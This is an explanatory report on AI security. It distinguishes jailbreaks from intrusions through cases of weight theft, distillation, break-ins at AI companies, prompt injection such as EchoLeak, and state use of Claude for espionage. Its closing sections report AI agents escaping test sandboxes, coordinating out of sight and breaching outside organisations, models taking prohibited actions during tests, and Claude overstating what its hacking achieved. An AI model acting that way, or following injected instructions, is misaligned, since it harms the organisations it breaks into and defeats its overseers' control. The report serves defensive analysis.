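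This case has features of both a jailbreak and a theft. The attacker uses an ordinary account and copies no file, and the developer can fix the service, as OpenAI and Google did by changing their APIs. But the attacker has recovered part of the actual weights and still has it after the fix.

### Distillation through false accounts

A competitor can also copy what a model does without recovering any of its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it can be cheap for small, specialised models. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes spending under $300 per model to imitate commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search.

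Copying a large model's abilities takes far more data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

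The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says a single request could look harmless, and that the pattern of similar requests across hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed the campaigns. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has responded with classifiers that detect such patterns, stricter identity checks and information sharing with other companies. A cap on outgoing traffic would not have helped, because at 1,000 words per exchange, the exchanges would total only about 100 gigabytes, spread among the replies to all other users.

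The distillers took Claude's outputs, not its weights. They still had to train a model of their own, and it would imitate Claude only in the areas they had asked about. As with stolen weights, though, the new model is outside Anthropic's control, and Anthropic expects such models to lack its safeguards.

How much the campaigns achieved is less certain. The evidence is largely account and network data that outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for export controls on AI chips, which it already supported. Others have made similar accusations. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Yet DeepSeek,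 the best known of the three companies, accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted.

Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, which AI companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms.

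Software flaws can make distillation more effective. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at Xint found a flaw in an OpenAI process called compaction that let them move reasoning traces from one model to another. Reasoning traces are the working a model produces on the way to an answer. A competitor could learn more from them than from the answer alone, so such a flaw might make it cheaper to copy a model's abilities.

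### Known leaks and thefts

By December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that an outsider had broken into a leading AI company and stolen the weights of a frontier model. Alper reports that few cases of stolen weights are known.

Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case is LLaMA, whose weights appeared online in March 2023 after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

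The closest recent case involved Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. Intruders used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. The company said the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of those accounts (quoted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026), but did not say what "incomplete" meant. Later in October, intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider and accessed more datasets and other AI-related data, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). This material may have included weights, but Fireworks reported no theft of a frontier developer's model.

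The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Stealing a file by copying it leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Several national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Laws that require companies to report a theft help only once the company knows about it.

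### Whether open-weight models make theft pointless

A thief may seem to gain little from stealing the weights of a top closed model if anyone can download a model nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of overall capability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On these figures, a thief would take a large risk for a lead of about four months.

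Many attackers would gain little from stealing a model's weights. Someone who wants a model to write scam emails can download an open-weight one and retrain it not to refuse, which is legal in many places and requires no break-in. Theft would give this person almost no extra capability. A year-old stolen model would also add little to what is freely available.

But four months is an average across many abilities. For cyberattacks, where misuse is a particular worry, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the overall gap by almost a factor of two, because open models do worse on tests whose questions are private. The AI newsletter Interconnects adds that standardised tests don't run models with the software they were trained to use, so any single figure is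 incomplete.

A lead of a few months over open-weight models can also matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released months later, did so every time. A thief who took Astra's weights soon after its release might have had an ability that no open-weight model offered. That advantage could last long enough for a serious attack before an open-weight model caught up.

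Epoch also compares publicly available models, but a thief inside a company's network might find a better one. Transformer reported that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing, without guardrails, an unreleased model that it described as even more capable than Sol. Stealing such a model would give a head start equal to the usual gap plus the time the company had held it back.

The gap may not stay at four months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says it had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI estimated it at three months. If the House committee is right that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, better defences against distillation would widen the gap further and make stolen weights more valuable.

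## Break-ins to servers, accounts and user data

Outsiders have broken into leading AI companies several times, but so far there has been no report that they took a frontier model's weights. They have read staff messages and customer records, and in one case used a model that its developer had withheld from the public. Most got in through the same weaknesses that intruders exploit at banks and shops.

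### Stolen logins, open databases and software bugs

The simplest way to break in is to use someone else's password or key. Attackers can collect one through a fake login page or malware on the victim's computer. In June 2023, the security firm Group-IB reported finding saved ChatGPT logins in data from 101,134 infected devices. Stealing them required no weakness at OpenAI. A customer's password or key exposes only that customer's account, but an employee's login may open internal documents or many customers' accounts, as the internal credentials did at Fireworks AI.

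In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open and control without logging in. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys. Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak told Reuters that DeepSeek took the database down in less than an hour, but that it was so easy to find that Wiz was probably not the first to do so.

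Anthropic made a similar mistake in March 2026, with less sensitive material. Fortune (2026) found that close to 3,000 unpublished items linked to the company's blog were publicly accessible, including a draft post about Mythos, a then-unannounced model. Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up its publishing system, and closed off the files after Fortune alerted the company. That spring it also accidentally included internal source code in a release of Claude Code, its coding assistant. The company said the release contained no customer data or credentials (Ghaffary and Anderson, *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code*). Neither leak was an intrusion, because Anthropic itself had put the material where anyone could get it.

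A software bug can expose data in the same way. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the problem to an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch user data from a cache, a fast temporary store. Many requests shared one connection to the cache, and the software matched replies to requests by their order. If the software cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the queue, and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover reply was the kind of data the next request expected, the software showed it to the wrong person.

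The bug had been in the library for some time, but a change OpenAI made to its server that day caused many more cancellations. During a nine-hour period, the bug may have shown other users the payment details of 1.2% of active subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The details included names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of cards, but not full card numbers. The people who saw this data were customers using the site normally.

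Attackers also look for bugs on purpose. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal systems through flaws in its developer community site and collected a reward for reporting them, according to Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026). The same month, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had used a previously unknown flaw to get out onto the internet. Over five days, the agent broke into several outside computers on its way into Hugging Face, an AI software company, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

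Internal documents can be valuable even when they contain no customer data. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The public learned of this in July 2024 from Cade Metz's New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, but RAND's work on the methods behind advanced models suggests that a short written explanation can be enough to reveal a useful idea. People with legitimate access can take such ideas too. According to Big Bang News, it emerged in October 2026 that the FBI was investigating an engineer accused of recording internal OpenAI meetings with a hidden device.

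### Suppliers

AI companies give some of their data to other firms, which also have to protect it. OpenAI used a company called Mixpanel to measure how people used the website for its API. In November 2025 an attacker got into Mixpanel's systems, but not OpenAI's, and exported a file about some of OpenAI's API customers. OpenAI told customers in a notice that the file held names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no chats, passwords, keys or payment details.

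Mixpanel discovered the attack on 9 November but did not give OpenAI the file until 25 November, so for 16 days OpenAI could not tell its customers exactly what the attacker had. Even with only a list of names and addresses, a criminal can send known customers convincing fake emails from OpenAI.

Intruders can also get into the AI company itself through a supplier's software. In October 2026, Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's internal systems. Its researchers had tried for several days without success. They then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through flaws in other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

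The two companies give different accounts of what Cathedral accessed. Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and workplace Slack messages, some of them about advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Big Bang News points out that Anthropic did not confirm the categories on Cathedral's list. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

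Both companies had a commercial interest in how the episode was presented. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and had recently signed contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. According to Inc. Russia, he thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with outside software suppliers, and that Anthropic could have done better.

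News outlets disagreed on whether Cathedral had permission. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* calls the work "authorized testing", while Diario de Cuyo's *Ciberataque a Anthropic* calls it unauthorised access. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses, so it had permission to look for a way in. But Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules by not disclosing everything it did once inside. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with normal practice. The test may therefore have started as authorised work and become an intrusion, depending on how far Cathedral's permission extended.

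### Altering a model

An intruder who can change a model's weights could retrain the model to behave badly in particular circumstances, for example by writing insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain company. If the altered version replaced the original, every customer would use it, and it might seem normal in all other conversations. An intruder could also tamper with the training data and wait for the developer to train the next model on it.

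Changing the system prompt is much easier than changing the weights, and it also affects every user. In May 2025, the AI company xAI's chatbot, Grok, began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, and promised new checks to stop employees from editing it without review, which suggests that an employee was responsible. The change was obvious because Grok kept raising the subject, but a subtler one might have lasted much longer.

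No leading developer appears to have reported that an outsider altered the weights of a model it was serving to customers. A company can check for this by computing a short code, called a fingerprint, from the weights file on its servers and comparing it with the fingerprint of the original file. If anyone has altered the file, the two fingerprints will differ. The check is reliable only if the intruder cannot also replace the original fingerprint.

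### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Instead, it gave access to 12 launch partners, itself included, and around 40 other organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. They were meant to use the model to repair their software before attackers had anything like it, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

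Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. The channel's members look for information about unreleased AI models. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a "third-party vendor environment", meaning the systems of an outside company that helps it develop its models.

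| Question | What Bloomberg reported | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use Mythos? | Yes, regularly since 7 April | It was investigating a report that they had |
| How did they get in? | Through a contractor's access and a guess at the model's location | The report concerned a vendor's environment |
| What did they use it for? | Nothing related to cybersecurity | It had not confirmed this |
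| Did they reach anything else? | Yes, other unreleased Anthropic models | It had found no sign of activity beyond the vendor's environment |

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating, not that the access had occurred, which is less than many headlines implied. The access still seems likely, because Bloomberg's source demonstrated the model live, which is harder to fake than a screenshot. The evidence that the group did nothing harmful is weaker, because it came from the same unnamed source, who had an obvious reason to play the episode down. According to reports collected by Jungco (2026) in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, that person worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had used that person's access.

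The reports also leave the exact route unclear. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, one member worked for a contractor, and the group used that person's access to get close to the model. It then guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Tom's Hardware traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to AI models, and says the hackers allegedly took about four terabytes. So a flaw in one supplier's software may have led to a leak at a second supplier, which then helped someone at a third reach a restricted model. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security gave a simpler account to Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, saying the users had reportedly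 got in "by just changing a model name".

In either version, correctly guessing the address should not have been enough. A web address only tells a computer where to send a request, and the server should still check whether the account may use that model. If the reports are right, that check was missing or let through people it should have stopped. Underhill advises companies to use addresses that outsiders can't predict, which would have made the guess harder. Limiting each contractor to the models needed for their work would have helped more, because the limit would still apply after someone learned the address.

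The group's access to Mythos was an intrusion because it lacked permission, however easy it was to get. Anthropic had chosen who could use the model, and this group was not on the list. If a contractor lent them access, the contractor had no right to do so. The Next Web fairly describes the weakness as a gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's, but it treats the episode as distinct from a conventional intrusion because the group did not bypass Anthropic's security.

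The group did not need to bypass a guardrail to do any of this. According to Tom's Hardware, it gave Mythos simple tasks such as making websites, which guardrails are not meant to block. Nobody reported that the group had copied the weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article describes only people using the model, although its headline says that users "leaked" it. They sent requests to a model running on someone else's servers, so Anthropic or the vendor could still stop them by withdrawing their access.

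Anthropic lost control over who used Mythos. It had relied mainly on the access list to keep the model away from attackers. Once past the list, a member of the group could have asked Mythos for help attacking a company, and would have faced only whatever refusals the model had learned.

Some commentators concluded that hostile governments must have got in too. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had access, China did as well. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) asks why anyone should assume foreign intelligence agencies did not. Neither offers evidence that a government used Mythos. Still, Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had legitimate access. An intelligence agency could bribe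 or deceive one of them as easily as a Discord group could befriend one.

After the first reports, according to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off their access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. No one had publicly identified the vendor. On 23 April, two days after Bloomberg's first report, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation since then.

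### How a company responds

After an intrusion, a company first has to shut the intruder out by cancelling the passwords and keys the intruder used and disconnecting the affected machines. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic also switched off the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

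Cancelling a key is a more certain fix than retraining a classifier after a jailbreak, because a cancelled key stops working for everyone who has a copy. But Anthropic could retrain Fable 5's classifier itself, while it had to wait for other companies to fix the software that Cathedral exploited.

The company then has to find out how far the intruder got, which is usually harder than shutting them out. After a jailbreak of a chat model, a developer that kept the logs can read the conversation and see exactly what the person obtained. But an intruder may have moved between machines, created new logins or deleted records of their activity. If the company misses one of those logins, the intruder can use it to get back in even after the company cancels the original password.

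Anthropic has investigated break-ins by its own models. In July 2026 it began checking whether Claude models had reached real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models had done, and found three incidents. Anthropic stopped all such tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. The tests ran on separate machines with no access to customer data or sensitive internal systems, which limited the risk inside Anthropic.

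In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first search had not included. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic missed an incident at first even though it had complete records of its own models' actions, and a company tracking a human intruder usually has much less evidence.

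Victims may not notice a break-in. Two of the organisations in the first three incidents told Anthropic that they had been unaware of the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune (2026).

People whose data has been exposed can often still protect themselves if they are told. After the ChatGPT bug, OpenAI contacted the subscribers whose payment details other users might have seen. After the Mixpanel breach, OpenAI stopped using the company and warned customers to watch for fake emails. But it told neither the public nor the FBI about the hacker who read its staff forum in 2023. According to Metz, its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. A company that investigates a jailbreak often has no victims to notify, because the people at risk are strangers whom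 the user might later harm.

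## Cases that combine or blur the two

In most of the cases so far, it was fairly easy to see whether a guardrail or an access rule had failed, but some incidents involve both. An outsider's email can get an AI office assistant to hand over private files. Thieves can use a stolen key to reach a model and then get round its refusals. Spies can jailbreak one company's model and use it to break into other companies. AI agents have also broken into companies without being jailbroken. The same two questions help to sort these cases: whose permission did someone exceed, and what did they reach?

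### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident on a shared computer. The compiler, which turned users' source code into working software, stored usage statistics in the folder where the operators kept their billing records, so it had permission to write there. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging notes. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it didn't check whose permission it was using. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that uses its own permissions on an outsider's behalf.

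Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the week's emails. The assistant's software joins the system prompt, the employee's request and the emails into one text, and the model computes its reply from all of it. If one of the emails contains an instruction to the assistant, the model may follow it, because nothing in the text reliably separates what the model should obey from what it should only summarise. A stranger who sends such an email could therefore exploit the assistant's access to the mailbox without having any of their own. NIST calls this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection.

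Developers try to prevent this by training models to rank the sources of their instructions. Damianakis and Psounis's *SoK*, a classification of prompt injections, summarises the ranking from several vendors' documents. The operator's system prompt outranks the user's message, and emails, web pages and uploaded files have no authority. But the model learns this ranking from examples, as it learns its refusals, and sometimes fails to apply it. Companies are therefore using a defence with the weaknesses of a guardrail to protect data that they normally protect with access rules.

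### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let them steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents, by sending an employee an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attacker didn't need an account at the company or a way to query Copilot directly. The email contained no malware and looked like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other material, follow the instructions in it, and send confidential details to the attacker's server while displaying its answer, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filters for injected instructions and outgoing links, as well as a restriction on which outside addresses the app could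 contact.

Copilot could read only what that employee was allowed to read. Limiting an assistant to its user's permissions reduces the damage from a jailbreak, but in EchoLeak it could protect only other people's files, and the attacker was after the employee's own.

A successful attack would be an intrusion, even though no one had to steal a password, because the attacker would exceed the permission of the company that owned the files and reach user data. It would not be a jailbreak, because finding internal documents and reporting what they contain is Copilot's normal work, not something its developer had trained it to refuse.

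Aim reported the flaw privately in January, Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and both disclosed it publicly on 11 June 2025. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high. Both agreed that an attacker needed no account and no help from the victim. They disagreed about whether the harm extended beyond the flawed component and whether the attacker could alter anything. The first question is hard to settle for a confused deputy like Copilot, which was the flawed component and also held the permissions to everything else.

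Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from an AI system in commercial use. But according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the data left Copilot in a controlled research demonstration, and Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers. EchoLeak is strong evidence that text in an email can cause a data breach, but not that criminals had used this method.

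The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Deep Research ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its network. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

### How prompt injection differs from jailbreaking

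Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, which the attacker tries to bypass to get content the model has learned to refuse. They define a prompt injection by its method, which is to override an application's or a user's instructions with the attacker's text. Getting a translation tool to write computer code is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the tool's own rules and the model isn't generally trained to refuse code. If someone gets weapon instructions from a model with no system prompt, they have jailbroken it without a prompt injection, since there were no application instructions to override.

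One piece of text, such as an email, can both hijack an assistant and get it to write malware that it would refuse to write for its own user.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define injection by the kind of authorisation that fails. In an indirect injection, the agent follows instructions from a source that has no authority, and the resulting action also fails to serve the user's task. If a user asks an assistant to find a recipe online and order the ingredients, the assistant acts on a stranger's text, but this is not an injection because the user requested the action. In a direct injection, an authorised user gives an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one, such as the system prompt.

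In practice, the quickest way to tell a jailbreak from a prompt injection is to identify the victim. A jailbreak gives the user what they wanted, whereas in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim and may never learn what happened. Direct injection is closer to a jailbreak because it harms the operator rather than the user.

Many writers use the terms more loosely. Reddy and Gujral, for example, list a well-known role-play attack on ChatGPT's content filters as a prompt injection, although Damianakis and Psounis would classify an attack on safety training as a jailbreak. This looser usage does little harm in a discussion of filters, but it can mislead people about whose data is at risk.

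### How often injections succeed

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of safety test results for leading models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures indirect prompt injection. iAfrica reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers compromising it within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the success rate for a single attack, assuming that every attack has the same independent chance of working.

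| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks | Implied rate for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | about 1 in 650 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5% | about 1 in 590 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 64.7% | about 1 in 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | about 1 in 6 |

A success rate of one in 650 can still be dangerous because email is cheap to send in bulk. On the same assumption, an attacker who sent one malicious email to each of 1,000 employees using Argon would have about a 79% chance of compromising at least one assistant. The real chance could be much lower, because a model may resist almost every attack in most situations and fail repeatedly in a few. Gray Swan also collects attacks from public competitions with cash prizes, so its attacks are probably better than most that reach an ordinary inbox. But the sender of a malicious email has no account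 that the AI company could suspend, which removes one of the main deterrents to repeated jailbreak attempts.

Gray Swan says it funds these public tests itself and keeps full control of the findings. It also does private evaluations for AI labs, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, but not the prompt injection benchmark, on which its Nemotron model had the worst published result.

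Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures jailbreaks separately. Single attempts to get help from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% of the time for biological weapons. These figures can't be compared directly with the injection rates, because the injection tests allow 15 attacks.

Anthropic's models came close behind Google's on prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic published a Gray Swan result of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Gray Swan now lists version 2.0 of its benchmark, so the July figures may come from an easier or harder test than the December ones.

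The same article reports that attackers failed in all 129 test scenarios when Opus 5 controlled a web browser with two extra layers of protection. One layer scans incoming text for hidden instructions and the other blocks dangerous actions. Without these layers, attackers succeeded 3.7% of the time. The layers helped, but the result doesn't show that the problem is solved, because even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, a true success rate of around 2% could still produce no successes in 129 tries. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but not, in practice, solve it, and OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said so publicly.

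Designers can contain the attack by limiting the damage a hijacked model can do. Many practitioners assume that no agent is safe if it combines access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. A company can remove one of the three, for example by stopping an assistant that reads confidential files from loading anything from the web. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft, after EchoLeak, added options to stop Copilot from reading outside messages. Excluding these messages makes Copilot safer but less useful, because some of them matter.

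Attackers are already trying prompt injection on the web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's finding that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

A stolen API key gets a thief past the access rules but not past the model's guardrails. Microsoft alleges that a network it calls Storm-2139 got past both. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten people it could not yet name in a US federal court in Virginia. In February 2025 it named four of them, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

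According to Microsoft, the network collected customers' publicly exposed login details and used them to get into accounts with its AI services. Some members built software to bypass the guardrails, others supplied it and resold the access, and buyers used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. These are Microsoft's allegations about people it was suing.

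The network committed an intrusion when it used the keys to access accounts without the account holders' permission. It also got round the content filters to obtain outputs that Microsoft does not allow any user to have, which was a jailbreak. It did not need the weights to do this.

The theft probably made the jailbreaks easier to keep up. A service can suspend an account after repeated attempts to get prohibited images, but if the key was stolen, the suspension falls on an innocent customer and the thief moves on to another key. The customer may also have to explain the images and the bill.

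Microsoft said that it cut off the network's access and strengthened its safeguards. It needed to do both, because the same software would have worked again with new keys if Microsoft had only cancelled the old ones. Better filters alone would not have stopped the thieves from using the accounts for anything the filters allowed.

### A jailbreak used to break into others

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. Anthropic said with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

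The group used Claude Code connected to ordinary hacking tools. It presented the work as defensive testing by a legitimate security firm and divided it into tasks that looked harmless on their own. This exploited the difficulty guardrails have with dual-use requests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

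The group first bypassed Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, which was a jailbreak. It then entered other organisations' systems without permission, which was an intrusion. Anthropic reported no break-in of its own systems. The group used Claude through Anthropic's normal service, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the group reached the weights or other customers' conversations.

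Copilot was a confused deputy in EchoLeak because the attack used its access to files that the email's sender could not reach. Claude was not one in the GTG-1002 case, since it had no special access to the targets. It gave the attackers skill and speed, but had to get through each organisation's defences as any intruder would.

The evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing both how capable Claude was and how well the company had responded. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details others would need to check it or look for the same intruders. Anthropic also corrected its description of Claude's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. It acknowledged that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as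 a secret discovery, so the group had to check Claude's results. The estimate of 80 to 90% is therefore better evidence of how much work the group gave Claude than of how much the group gained by doing so.

Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and improved its detection. These steps could not remove an intruder from a victim's network, so each victim had to do that itself.

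### Agents that broke in without a jailbreak

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. Nearly a week later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. The attack came from a cybersecurity test of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026). Hugging Face said the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and consisted of thousands of small automated decisions.

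METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They focused on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said its staff noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May.

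The three break-ins that Anthropic found in its test records and disclosed on 30 July involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. (Mousicos writes "Opus 5.7", apparently by mistake.) The models gained access to production infrastructure, the systems that the organisations used to run their business. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

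These were intrusions, because the agents reached systems without the owners' permission. Neither company had asked its models to attack those organisations, and nobody had jailbroken the agents. The question about permission was written with human attackers in mind, but here no person intended to access a system without permission. Computer-crime law determines whether that affects legal responsibility, but the victims had to make the same repairs either way.

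Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that in many of the recent attacks by AI agents, the models were running with their usual cybersecurity guardrails switched off. According to the newsletter, the public versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would almost certainly refuse to carry out similar attacks. Developers have reason to switch guardrails off in such tests, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But this makes the attacks poor evidence of how well the guardrails on public models work.

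These cases are better evidence of what capable models do when a guardrail is missing. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, which the institute defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Most cheating is far less serious than breaking into a company, but it doesn't require a jailbreak either.

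When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, the models' guardrails interfered, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Analysing an attack is also dual-use work, and the guardrails couldn't identify Hugging Face as the victim.

### Whether the distinction survives agents

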